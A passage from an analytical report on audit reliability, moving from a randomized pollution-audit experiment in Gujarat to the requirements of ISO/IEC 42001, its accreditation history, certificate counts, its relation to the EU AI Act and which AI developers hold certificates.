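Plants in the reformed system then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system also contributed to the difference, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

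The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The regulator's enforcement explains this well, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit.

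Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them. They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the money, and one who faces checks but needs the plant's business next year still has a reason to be lenient. They have some evidence on the bonus for accuracy, since reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the reformed system when the bonus began. That comparison wasn't randomized, though, because the bonus started for all of those plants at once.

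The experiment lasted two years, and over a longer period the staff who did the re-checks might also have begun to collude with auditors. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from lower pollution was $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers later promoted the findings among Indian government agencies and with the EPA.

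### From pollution audits to ISO audits

Duflo and colleagues list ISO 14001 certification among the markets in which the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor, and they believe that all these markets share the resulting conflict of interest. That part of their finding applies most easily to ISO certification. The Gujarat auditors filed false reports even though they were subject to rules on qualifications and rotation and could lose their licence. Similar rules for ISO auditors are therefore weak reassurance unless someone enforces them.

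The size of the problem may be quite different for ISO auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors have better incentives in a market with a few large firms, because each has a reputation to protect. A certification body that works in dozens of countries has more to lose from a scandal than a small audit firm in Surat. But they add that recent American experience suggests reports can be unreliable without oversight even in very concentrated markets. Accreditation bodies provide some oversight of ISO auditors, but the experiment can't show whether that oversight is enough.

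Re-checks of ISO audits would also be harder. A second team can measure dust from the same boiler ten days later and compare the two readings. ISO auditors judge a whole system from a sample, so two honest auditors who pick different samples may find different faults. A useful re-check would have to focus on failures that any competent auditor should have noticed, such as internal audits that never took place.

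Better ISO audits would not necessarily reduce pollution either. In Gujarat, the auditor's report went to a regulator that could close the plant, whereas most buyers from a firm certified to ISO 14001 see only the certificate. A stricter auditor could refuse or withdraw the certificate, but this would hurt the firm only if its buyers checked and cared.

Gujarat's plants were also required by law to submit an audit or risk closure, although about three in ten failed to do so in any given year. ISO certification is voluntary, so a scheme that assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund might lose clients to a more lenient competitor. It could keep them if enough large buyers refused to accept any other certificate.

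## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and what its auditors check

An auditor can record a nonconformity only against a written requirement, so certification cannot require more than the standard does. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 42001 is about 50 pages long, and only some of those pages are binding. In ISO texts, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

| Part | Pages | Content | How binding it is |
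|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses 4–10 | 12 | Requirements for the management system | All of it is mandatory |
| Annex A | 4 | 38 controls | The organisation must consider them but may leave some out, with reasons |
| Annex B | 25 | Guidance on each control | The organisation must consider it but need not follow it or explain why not |
| Annexes C and D | 5 | Possible objectives, sources of risk, links to other standards | Information only |

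About half of the document is therefore advice.

### What the clauses demand

Clause 4 requires an organisation to determine its role, such as developing AI models, selling a product built on somebody else's model, or only using AI in its own work. This role affects which requirements and controls are relevant to it. The organisation must also identify the outside parties with a stake in its AI, such as customers and regulators, and decide which of their demands its management system will address. It must put the system's scope in writing.

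Clause 5 requires top managers to adopt an AI policy that commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to improving the system continually. They must share the policy inside the organisation, but need to show it to outsiders only "as appropriate".

Clause 6 contains most of what is specific to AI. It requires the organisation to do four things:

1. Set risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
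2. Carry out an AI system impact assessment, which covers what the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies.
3. Assess the risks in the light of that. For each risk, the organisation estimates the consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, and where applicable the likelihood, and compares the result with its criteria.
4. Choose controls for the risks it will not accept and write a treatment plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

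Clause 6 does not limit the duty to assess impact to systems with a high potential impact, although Dhiman describes it as applying only to them. But under the guidance in Annex B, each organisation defines the circumstances that call for an assessment, so a company could probably write a procedure that exempts minor systems.

The remaining clauses cover how the organisation carries out its plans. It must keep evidence that its staff are competent (clause 7). It must repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes, and it must control the outside products and services its system relies on (clause 8). Internal auditors and top managers must review the system (clause 9). When something goes wrong, the organisation must deal with the consequences, look for the cause and check whether the same fault exists elsewhere (clause 10).

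No organisation can opt out of these clauses, but each organisation sets nearly all the quantities in them, including how much risk is acceptable, how often to repeat the assessments and what error rate is acceptable for release. Its objectives need to be measurable only "if practicable". Dhiman notes that the standard leaves the meaning of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or, in the EU, the law.

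The standard is this open because the same text has to serve a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays and a shop that uses it to write product descriptions, and no single error rate would suit both. But this leaves auditors with little to measure against. Before the standard came out, the Standards Council of Canada, which accredits certification bodies there, ran a pilot that tried an audit of an organisation's management system alongside reviews of particular AI products. According to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025), a key lesson was that the standard is "intentionally general". In riskier settings, the Council wants organisations to combine it with schemes for their own sector that add testable criteria and sampling rules, as food safety schemes do.

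### The controls and the reasons for leaving them out

A control is a measure, such as a test, a rule or a log, that changes or maintains a risk. Annex A has nine groups of controls.

| Group | Controls | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Writing an AI policy, fitting it to other policies, reviewing it |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Assigning roles, giving staff a way to report concerns |
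| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computers and people behind a system |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | A process for it, effects on individuals and society, keeping the results |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Objectives, design, testing, release, monitoring, event logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Where data come from, their quality, how staff prepare them |
| A.8 Information for outsiders | 4 | Instructions for users, reports of harm, news of incidents |
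| A.9 Use | 3 | Rules and objectives for responsible use, keeping to the intended use |
| A.10 Other parties | 3 | Dividing responsibilities with suppliers, partners and customers |

The organisation lists the controls it needs in its statement of applicability and must justify those it includes and those it leaves out. It can leave out a control because its risk assessment shows no need for it, and it can add controls of its own. Leaving out some controls makes little difference because the standard's clauses impose the same duty. For example, a company that left out all of group A.5 would still have to carry out impact assessments under clauses 6 and 8.

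Two companies with identical certificates may apply quite different controls, so a buyer learns more from the statement of applicability than from the certificate. But a company only has to make its controls available to outsiders "as appropriate", which gives it some discretion to refuse.

Of the 38 controls, 25 require the organisation to document something. This suits auditors, who can check a document, and having to write down test criteria may make people think harder about them. But the wording sometimes doesn't require the organisation to do what it has documented. The control on testing requires an organisation to define and document its tests and to specify criteria for using them. Evaluating the system against the documented criteria is only a recommendation, in Annex B.

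A company that wrote a test plan but never ran it would still have trouble with its auditor. Clause 8 requires the company to put its controls into practice, and another control requires it to make sure that a system meets "appropriate requirements" before deployment, but the company decides what is appropriate. If a system misses its targets, Annex B recommends that the company reconsider or manage the shortfall, which need not mean holding the system back.

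### A chatbot from risk assessment to audit

Suppose an electricity supplier has a chatbot that answers household customers' questions about bills, tariffs and power cuts. The chatbot runs on a language model that the supplier rents from a developer. The supplier chooses "customer-service chatbot for household customers" as its scope, which leaves out the AI it uses to screen job applicants.

It scores each risk's likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, multiplies the two scores, and treats any risk that scores 10 or more. The standard requires only a method that can give consistent, valid and comparable results, and does not prescribe this arithmetic.

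| Risk | Likelihood | Consequence | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot quotes an old tariff | 4 | 2 | 8 | Accept |
| It shows a customer someone else's account | 3 | 4 | 12 | Treat |
| It fails to pass on a message that medical equipment has lost power | 2 | 3, then 5 | 6, then 10 | Accept, then treat |

The impact assessment changes the last row. The supplier's staff first thought of a missed message as a complaint to deal with. For the assessment, they have to consider the people affected, including the elderly and disabled people whom Annex B mentions, and they realise that a customer on a home ventilator could die. The assessment must also cover foreseeable misuse, such as a fraudster posing as a customer to get an address.

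No clause of the standard limits how much risk an organization may accept. If the supplier had set its threshold at 15 instead of 10, it would have accepted all three risks and could still have conformed. An auditor might object that the threshold contradicted the supplier's own AI policy, or that the law requires the supplier to protect account details.

The supplier then chooses its controls. The chatbot must pass any message about medical equipment to a member of staff, and it can open an account only after the customer logs in. Before each release, staff test it with 500 questions, and the supplier allows at most 10 wrong answers. The supplier also keeps event logs, tells customers that they are talking to a machine and gives them a way to report harm. It leaves out the control on data preparation because it does not train models.

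The auditor can't look at everything, but a reasonable sample might include the following.

| What the auditor looks at | What would be a failure |
|---|---|
| The list of risks and the managers' approval | Nobody with authority accepted the tariff risk |
| Test results for the last three releases | The supplier released a version with 14 wrong answers |
| 30 logged conversations about medical equipment | The chatbot kept one of them to itself |
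| Records on the model's developer | The developer replaced the model in March, and nobody considered whether to repeat the risk assessment |
| One customer's report of harm | The supplier apologised but never looked for the cause |
| The reason for leaving out data preparation | Staff have been retraining the model on old conversations |
| Minutes of the last management review | Managers never discussed the internal auditors' findings |

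The supplier chooses its own limit of 10 wrong answers, and the auditor does not have to ask the chatbot any questions.

Sampling also limits what the auditor can find. If the chatbot mishandles 1 per cent of conversations about medical equipment, a random sample of 30 of them has a 74 per cent chance (0.99³⁰) of containing no failures. If it mishandles 5 per cent, the chance of missing the problem is still 21 per cent. The supplier's own monitoring matters more than the auditor's visit, because a computer can search every log every day.

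### A guide to impact assessment and rules for auditors

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42005, a guide to AI system impact assessment, in May 2025. It advises companies on when to assess a system, whose interests to consider and how to record the results, which clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers only briefly. This advice might have led the electricity supplier to think of the ventilator sooner. But the guide is optional, so a company can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without using it. The only document that ISO/IEC 42001 incorporates into its requirements is ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms.

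ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, is for the certification bodies. They already had to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for auditing management systems, and ISO presents the new standard as a supplement to those rules, on the grounds that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a company manages AI. It covers several matters:

- **Competence.** Auditors need both general and specific technical competence and must demonstrate their knowledge and experience. Separate rules apply when a certification body brings in outside auditors or technical experts.
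- **Impartiality.** The standard has its own provisions on conflicts of interest.
- **Audit time.** A binding annex governs how long an audit should take, and nine pages of worked examples follow it.
- **The certificate.** The standard adds requirements for certificates on AI management systems and offers a template, which is optional.

Duflo and colleagues found that plants in Gujarat paid less for an audit than an honest one would have cost. Common rules on audit time help address this weakness by making it harder for a certification body to win clients with a much shorter audit than its competitors offer, although an auditor can still waste the time.

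Competence may be the hardest of these requirements to keep up with. In Accounting Today's 2024 article *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*, Avani Desai, chief executive of the American audit firm Schellman, said that no existing framework dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Desai thought that people were probably not trained for whatever came next. By late 2026, companies were using agents widely. A certificate lasts three years, and the technology it covers can easily go through several generations in that time.

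### When accredited certification began

Accreditation bodies began work on ISO/IEC 42001 before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), which accredits certification bodies in the United States, opened its programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024, a month after the standard appeared. By August, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, 15 certification bodies had applied and a few were close to finishing.

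Schellman (2024) announced on 24 September 2024 that it was the first to receive ANAB's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. It was therefore already accredited when the AI developer Anthropic announced its certification by Schellman in January 2025. A secondary account wrongly dates the accreditation to January 2026.

The process took about eight months, according to Accounting Today. It was new to everyone, including ANAB. ANAB watched Schellman audit Evisort, which makes software for managing contracts, and gave several rounds of feedback. It then watched Schellman audit StackAware, a company that advises on AI risk, and finally visited Schellman's office to examine its procedures.

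At first the process required audited companies to make their algorithms transparent. Desai objected that algorithms are often trade secrets, and ANAB eventually agreed. The objection is reasonable, since no clause of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to publish its algorithms. But auditors who can't examine how a system works have to rely more on the company's own records when they check for bias or false answers. Schellman also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it had signed 26 clients for the new certificate by the time of the article, and Desai thought few organisations would ever want to disclose their algorithms.

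In October 2024, ANAB accredited a second American firm, A-LIGN, to certify organizations to ISO/IEC 42001. A-LIGN had issued its first certificate for the standard in September, to the AI video company Synthesia, and it announced that Synthesia and its other existing customers would now have accredited certification. This may have been proper if the earlier audits met ANAB's requirements, but anyone who relied on Synthesia's certificate in September was trusting an auditor that ANAB had not yet accredited for this standard.

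Accreditation came later outside the United States. Canada's first accredited certification body for the standard was MHM Advisory. The Standards Council approved it using a draft of ISO/IEC 42006, and it had to move to the final version after July 2025. The British certification body BSI (2025) announced on 17 November 2025 that it had accreditation from both UKAS and its Dutch counterpart, the Raad voor Accreditatie. BSI said it was the first body UKAS had accredited for this standard, and UKAS confirmed this, so nobody could get a UKAS-accredited certificate until nearly two years after the standard came out. By then, Schellman had been accredited in the United States for almost 14 months.

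More firms joined the American programme around the same time. DEKRA (2025) announced its ANAB accreditation in November 2025, DQS (2026) followed in February 2026, and BSI (2026) added ANAB accreditation to the two it already held on 10 March. According to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001*, certification bodies in its programme must now meet both ISO/IEC 42006 and a rule of ANAB's own.

### How reliable the certification bodies are

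Accreditation is voluntary, so a firm can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without it. In a November 2025 announcement, BSI described firms racing to advertise AI audits and warned of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited providers. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory similarly warned of cheap offers from unaccredited firms. Both companies compete with the firms they warned about, and neither named a bad certificate in its announcement, so their warnings are weak evidence of how common bad certificates are.

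The reasoning behind them is sound, though, since lenient auditors make every certificate less informative, as in the signalling example. AI certificates may be especially vulnerable to this because the standard contains so few fixed criteria. A buyer who doubts a software company's risk assessment would need to see it, but the company may treat it as confidential.

Accreditation reduces this risk but does not remove it, because auditors know when ANAB is watching and have good reason to be thorough then. Re-checks like those in Gujarat would cover audits that nobody had watched. For example, if the electricity supplier had kept its logs, a second auditor could draw another 30 conversations from the same month and compare the results.

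## How many ISO/IEC 42001 certificates exist and who asks for them

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates still seem rare. In mid-2026, two and a half years after the standard came out, companies in South Africa and Austria were announcing that they were among the first in their countries to hold one. Global ACI announced the first official worldwide count in October 2026 with the results of the ISO Survey 2025, the first edition to include the standard.

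The survey counts accredited certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025. It found 1,611,729 for ISO 9001, 739,390 for ISO 14001 and 599,532 for ISO 45001, a standard for health and safety at work. The total was about 3.28 million, so roughly 330,000 certificates were for the other standards it covers, including ISO/IEC 42001.

Older standards account for most of those. The figures in Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), an infographic by a certification body, add up to about 271,000 certificates for the smaller standards a year earlier. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore can't have had many more than 60,000 unless some of the others shrank. The true number is probably far lower, because any growth in the other small standards would account for part of the increase. The exact number would be in the survey's own table for the standard.

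Aventra Group's press release *Among the Giants* (2026) gives a much smaller figure. It says that the Malaysian technology company is one of fewer than 400 organisations in the world with the certificate. If that is right, there is about one certified organisation for every 4,000 ISO 9001 certificates. But the company is advertising its place in an "elite tier" and has little reason to look for a higher number, so the figure needs checking before it can be treated as a count.

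### Two years in, compared with older standards

The survey date falls almost exactly two years after ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, so the standard can be compared with older ones at the same age. ISO 14001 is the best documented of these. *Weltweite Anzahl an ISO 14001 Zertifikaten* (2025), a data series from Umweltbundesamt, the German environment agency, lists 1,491 certificates at the end of 1996, the year ISO 14001 was published, then 4,433 in 1997 and 7,887 in 1998. If Aventra's figure is roughly right, ISO/IEC 42001 has about a twentieth as many certificates as ISO 14001 had after two years.

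ISO 9001 cannot be compared in this way, because the survey's figures begin six years after the standard was published. ISO 9001 passed a million certificates in 2009.

ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, is probably a better guide to how ISO/IEC 42001 will grow, because both appeal to the same kind of company. Quality Digest's *ISO 9001 Certifications Top 1M Mark* (2010), which carried ISO's announcement, reported that information security certificates had "rocketed". Yet ISO (2017) counted only 27,536 at the end of 2015, ten years after the standard was published. ISO 14001 had 128,211 at the same age, nearly five times as many. A certificate aimed mainly at technology companies can therefore grow fast for years and still be uncommon compared with ISO 9001.

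ISO 45001 had the fastest start. CQI's *2020 ISO Survey of Management System Standards reveals 17% increase in certifications* gives 11,952 certificates in 2018, the year ISO published it, 38,654 in 2019 and 190,481 in 2020. But it is a poor benchmark for ISO/IEC 42001 because it replaced an older health and safety standard, OHSAS 18001, and many companies were exchanging their old certificates for new ones. ISO 14001 and ISO/IEC 27001 also had British forerunners, so some companies already had a suitable system when the international version appeared, while companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 mostly had to build one.

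Companies also had to wait for accredited auditors. The survey covers only about 15 months of accredited certification in the United States. It probably includes few UKAS-accredited certificates, since BSI announced its accreditation only in November 2025, and CEPA, an American think tank, dates it to January 2026. A low total for 2025 would therefore reflect the supply of auditors as much as demand from companies. The 2026 count will be a better measure of demand.

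### How the totals mislead

ISO counted 1,265,216 ISO 9001 certificates in 2022, 837,978 in 2023 and 1,474,118 in 2024. China's accreditation body took no part in the 2023 survey, as Umweltbundesamt notes, so that year's total left out hundreds of thousands of Chinese certificates that were counted again in 2024. Kline writes in *ISO 9001 Certification Number* that the reason for China's absence is unknown.

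The figures look very different when China is excluded from all three years. Statista's *Countries with the highest number of valid ISO 9001 certificates worldwide* (2024) gives the Chinese figure for 2022, and the last column is calculated by subtraction.

| ISO 9001 certificates | World total | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,265,216 | about 552,000 | about 713,000 |
| 2023 | 837,978 | not reported | about 838,000 |
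| 2024 | 1,474,118 | 651,851 | about 822,000 |

Outside China, the count rose in the year the total appeared to collapse, then fell slightly in 2024, when the total appeared to recover. Global STD reports the change from 2023 to 2024 as a variation of 76 per cent. For ISO 14001 it reports 125 per cent, although the count outside China fell from about 300,000 to about 295,000. These percentages reflect China's return to the survey rather than growth in certification.

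Even the last column is approximate. A rise of 125,000 certificates outside China in one year is suspiciously large, and Kline cites an estimate that the United States lost more than 2,700 over the same period. Part of the rise may come from certification bodies that reported in 2023 but not in 2022. ISO attributes the fluctuations to changes in how many certification bodies take part and how many certificates they report.

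When China takes part in the ISO survey, it accounts for much of the total. In 2024 it had 44 per cent of the world's ISO 9001 certificates, 56 per cent of those for ISO 14001 and 66 per cent of those for ISO 45001. In its note on the 2020 survey, ISO attributed the faster growth of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 mainly to China. Worldwide trends in these standards therefore largely reflect China, and may be a poor guide to what companies are doing in Germany or Brazil.

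A change in survey method can also look like a change in the number of certificates. The reported number of ISO 14001 certificates fell from 362,610 in 2017 to 307,059 in 2018, but ISO had changed how it ran the survey, and Umweltbundesamt warns that figures from 2018 onwards are not comparable with earlier ones. Any chart that draws a single line from the 1990s to the present has this problem.

Totals also depend on whether a source counts certificates, sites or organisations. One certificate can cover many sites, and the 1.6 million ISO 9001 certificates in the 2025 survey cover 2.4 million sites. A company can also hold several certificates for different parts of its business. Aventra's "fewer than 400" refers to organisations, so it would not necessarily contradict a survey total of 500 certificates or 900 sites.

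The IAF's public database, CertSearch, is a second source of counts. IAF CertSearch's *Market Intelligence* explains that the ISO Survey collects its figures separately, from certification bodies that may or may not be in the database. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not require certification bodies to upload their certificates, and its *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* warns that uploading them voluntarily may break accreditation law. A CertSearch count could therefore easily miss German companies with valid certificates.

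These problems are worse for a standard with few certificates. Suppose ISO/IEC 42001 has 400 certificates and one certification body issued 80 of them. If that body forgets to answer next year's survey, the total falls by a fifth without any company losing its certificate. If it answers and a Chinese competitor reports 400 certificates for the first time, the total doubles. Neither change would mean that companies' interest in the standard had changed. The survey also excludes certificates from unaccredited auditors, which may be fairly common for a standard that had few accredited auditors at first.

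### Who certifies first

The known early holders, including Evisort, StackAware and Anthropic, mostly sell technology or professional advice. Snode Technologies, a South African firm that sells AI-led defence against cyberattacks, later announced its certification in *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance* (2026). Grant Thornton Austria, an accounting and tax firm that presents itself as a pioneer in the responsible use of AI, announced its own in *Verantwortungsvolle KI* (2026).

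These organisations give different reasons. Aventra's is closest to the export explanation. It says the certificate will help companies in Asia and the Pacific expand into tightly regulated foreign markets, and it blames a "trust deficit" for holding back AI in the region. Signalling theory predicts much the same for a supplier far from its buyers. But Aventra does not name any foreign customer that asked for the certificate.

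Saudi Arabia looks more like a case of domestic promotion. According to BSI's *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification* (2026), the Saudi Standards, Metrology and Quality Organization, the government's national standards body, was the first organisation there to get a certificate from BSI. It has no foreign buyers to reassure. BSI links the certificate to Vision 2030, the government's economic programme, and to heavy public investment in AI. Countries that helped to draft ISO 14001 later had more certificates for it, so an enthusiastic standards body may well lead to more ISO/IEC 42001 certificates too.

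Colombia adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard in September 2025. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, told clients that certification would build trust with customers, investors and authorities. A company can be audited against the ISO text in any country, even without national adoption, but adoption gives officials and local consultants a national standard to promote.

It is harder to see companies imitating each other. Aventra stresses that only a single-digit number of Malaysian organisations hold the certificate, and Snode and Grant Thornton Austria stress how early they are, so all three are trying to stand out from their competitors rather than catch up with them.

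Press releases are a biased sample, however. A company that was the first in its country to be certified has more reason to announce it than one that certified because its largest customer insisted, which may say nothing. Each country can have only one first, so five certificates in five different capitals might produce more news than a hundred in California, and a collection of such announcements will make the standard look more evenly spread across the world than it is.

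Holders of earlier certificates seem to have a head start. Aventra already had ISO/IEC 27001 certification and a SOC 2 Type II report (an American type of auditor's report on how a service company protects its customers' data), and it has merged both with ISO/IEC 42001 into one system. If ISO/IEC 42001 spreads mainly among companies that hold ISO/IEC 27001, the United States should be better represented than it was under ISO 14001. In 2024 it had 4.4 per cent of the world's ISO/IEC 27001 certificates but 0.8 per cent of ISO 14001 certificates.

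The survey's country figures will allow a first test of this, but not yet a panel study like those of the older standards, because the survey has only one year of data for ISO/IEC 42001. There are so few certificates that many countries will have none or only a handful, and a single active consultant could move a country up the ranking. A researcher would also need to measure exports of software and other services, which customs officers don't record as they do goods.

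The industry figures may be even less useful. Most ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in the 2024 survey evidently had no industry recorded. The top five industries had only about 8,000 of the 96,709 certificates, and the fifth had just 598, so it would take about 150 more industries of that size to account for the rest. Mesopartner, a consultancy that analysed the 2018 and 2019 surveys, put the usual share without an industry at only about 10 per cent. Unless reporting improves, the survey won't reliably show whether AI developers, banks or hospitals are getting ISO/IEC 42001 certificates first.

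### Who asks for the certificate

Evidence of demand comes largely from people who sell certificates or have just bought one. Aventra says that purchasing, legal and risk teams routinely delay new software for months while they review the supplier, and that its certificate lets customers "entirely bypass" these reviews. The delays are believable, but customers decide whether to skip the reviews, and they may well accept the certificate in place of some questions and still ask the others.

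Aventra also says that customers worry about liability for data and about unclear regulation, both of which are risks to the customers themselves. This fits the prediction that buyers press hardest for certificates that protect them, and Aventra gives no sign that customers are asking about harm to anyone else.

In September 2026, BSI's chief executive argued that competition among Chinese companies abroad has shifted from "what to produce" to "how to operate", according to Yicai Global's *Standards, Trust Are Key Strategic Edges as Chinese Firms Enter New Globalization* (2026). If foreign buyers do judge Chinese companies by how they operate, process standards will matter more. But this is an opinion about where the market is going, not a record of what buyers have asked for, and BSI earns money from certifying such companies.

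Surveys of business leaders don't settle the matter either. For *Trust in AI* (2025), BSI studied annual reports and polled more than 850 leaders in eight countries, first in February 2025 and again in August. Such a poll can show that executives worry about AI, but it is much weaker evidence that they would reject a supplier, because they can say trust is important without having to turn down the cheapest bidder and pay more. BSI also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells certification.

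A survey by an organisation of standards users has less commercial interest behind it. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* summarises 861 responses, mostly from European organisations and small and medium-sized firms. Respondents adopted standards mainly for quality and safety, and also cited legal compliance and supplier requirements as reasons for using them day to day. This supports the idea that business relationships help keep standards in use. However, the survey covers standards of every kind, including technical ones for screws and plugs, so it can't show that anyone is asking for ISO/IEC 42001.

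A better survey would ask purchasing managers how many of their tenders in the past year named the standard, how many bidders lacked it, and whether any of those bidders won. The last question matters most because if uncertified bidders win as often as certified ones, the clause has no practical effect.

Written rules in public tenders and in the supplier codes of large technology companies would be stronger evidence than any poll. Microsoft's Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance programme, which sets conditions for companies that handle Microsoft's data, is an obvious one to check. Even if such a code mentions ISO/IEC 42001, the pressure on suppliers may still be weak. If the code accepts the certificate as one of several kinds of proof, a supplier can choose a cheaper one, as General Motors' suppliers could with an affidavit. If the code applies only to suppliers whose AI makes sensitive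 decisions about people, it may reach a few dozen companies out of thousands. Suppliers can also easily ignore a requirement that carries no penalty, as most of Ford's did.

Even so, a rule from one very large buyer could matter more for ISO/IEC 42001 than it did for ISO 14001. If only a few hundred certificates exist worldwide, a buyer that persuaded 200 AI suppliers to certify would raise the total by half or more. The standard's early growth may then reflect the purchasing policy of one or two companies, and a researcher with only country totals would probably mistake this for a general effect of trade.

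### The position under the EU AI Act

European law could lead companies to seek certification even when their buyers don't ask for it. In 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. Their members, the national standards institutes, have to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. However, being certified to it does not establish that a company complies with the EU's AI Act.

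Under Article 40 of the Act, only a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, gives a presumption of conformity. Adoption by CEN and CENELEC is not enough by itself. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show otherwise.

There are good reasons not to treat ISO/IEC 42001 as equivalent to the EU AI Act's requirements. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to have a quality management system that includes testing procedures, data management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Act also requires providers to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights through design as far as technically feasible, whereas under ISO/IEC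 42001 the company decides what level of risk is acceptable.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and finds that it wrongly rejects qualified older candidates. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company could compare this risk with its own criteria, have a manager accept the risk and keep its certificate, unless a law or policy within its system forbade this. Under the Act, it would have to show that it had done what was feasible to remove the fault. Its ISO records would be useful evidence of when it found the problem and who decided what to do, but they would not be a defence in themselves.

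CEN and CENELEC are therefore writing a separate standard for Article 17, and they put a draft, prEN 18286, out for public comment in October 2025. The standard can give a presumption of conformity only once they have finished it and the Commission has cited it. Article 17 also does not apply to a developer merely because it trains a general-purpose model. The Act covers those models in a different chapter, which lets developers use a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

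The separate standard, prEN 18286, could help or hurt ISO/IEC 42001. A company that has already assigned responsibilities, trained internal auditors and set up incident records will need less work to meet prEN 18286, and consultants will no doubt sell the two together. But a European company that can afford only one will have a strong reason to choose the one with legal effect. ISO 9001 had no such competitor in the 1990s, because EU law referred to ISO 9001 itself.

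## Which AI developers are certified, and for what

At least seven AI developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle. OpenAI is probably an eighth, although neither the date nor the issuer of its certificate is public. Most of the certificates cover paid services, and the companies rarely say whether the teams that train the models are also covered.

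### The public record

AWS announced its certificate in November 2024. It covers four services: Amazon Bedrock, which rents out AI models; Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant; and Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe, which turn scanned documents and speech into text. Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that auditors returned in November 2025 and had no findings.

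Google came next, announcing a certificate for its Gemini chatbot on 6 December 2024 (Google, *HIPAA and additional ISO certifications for the Gemini app*, 2024) and one for its cloud business twelve days later (Manfra, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, 2024). Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* now describes a single certificate that covers Google Cloud Platform, the Workspace office software and the Gemini app.

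Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 and named Schellman as the issuer (Anthropic, 2025). Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, announced its own on 27 June (Cohere, 2025), and its *Trust Center* lists an official certificate.

Microsoft has had two groups of products certified. The first consists of Azure AI Foundry Models, a catalogue of models that customers can rent, and Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff. Microsoft's page on these products names Mastermind, a firm accredited by IAS, as the certifier. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* covers the second group, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Neither page gives a date, but Microsoft held at least one certificate by 20 November 2025, when *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Om_Vaiti, 2025) announced a further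 award that builds on it.

Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that Schellman certified the management system for IBM's Granite family of language models after a process of less than three months, and found no nonconformities. Schellman also certified Oracle's five AI management systems, which cover its cloud AI services, health services, life sciences software, business applications and NetSuite accounting products.

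| Holder | First announced | Certifier | Scope | Role claimed | Latest audit made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | November 2024 | Not named | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract, Transcribe | Not stated | Surveillance, November 2025 |
| Google | December 2024 | Not named | Cloud Platform, Workspace, Gemini app | Not stated | First certification |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Schellman | "Our AI management system" | Not stated | First certification |
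| Cohere | June 2025 | Not named | Not stated | Not stated | First certification |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Undated | Mastermind | Azure AI Foundry Models, Security Copilot | Not stated | First certification |
| Microsoft (365) | Undated | Not named | Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Chat | Not stated | "Regular" audits, no dates |
| IBM | Undated | Schellman | Granite language models | Not stated | First certification |
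| Oracle | Undated | Schellman | Five systems for separate service lines | Producer and provider, for health services | First certification |
| OpenAI | No public certificate found | Not named | Consumer and business products and models | Producer and provider | None |
| Mistral | No public certificate found | – | – | – | – |
| xAI | No public certificate found | – | – | – | – |

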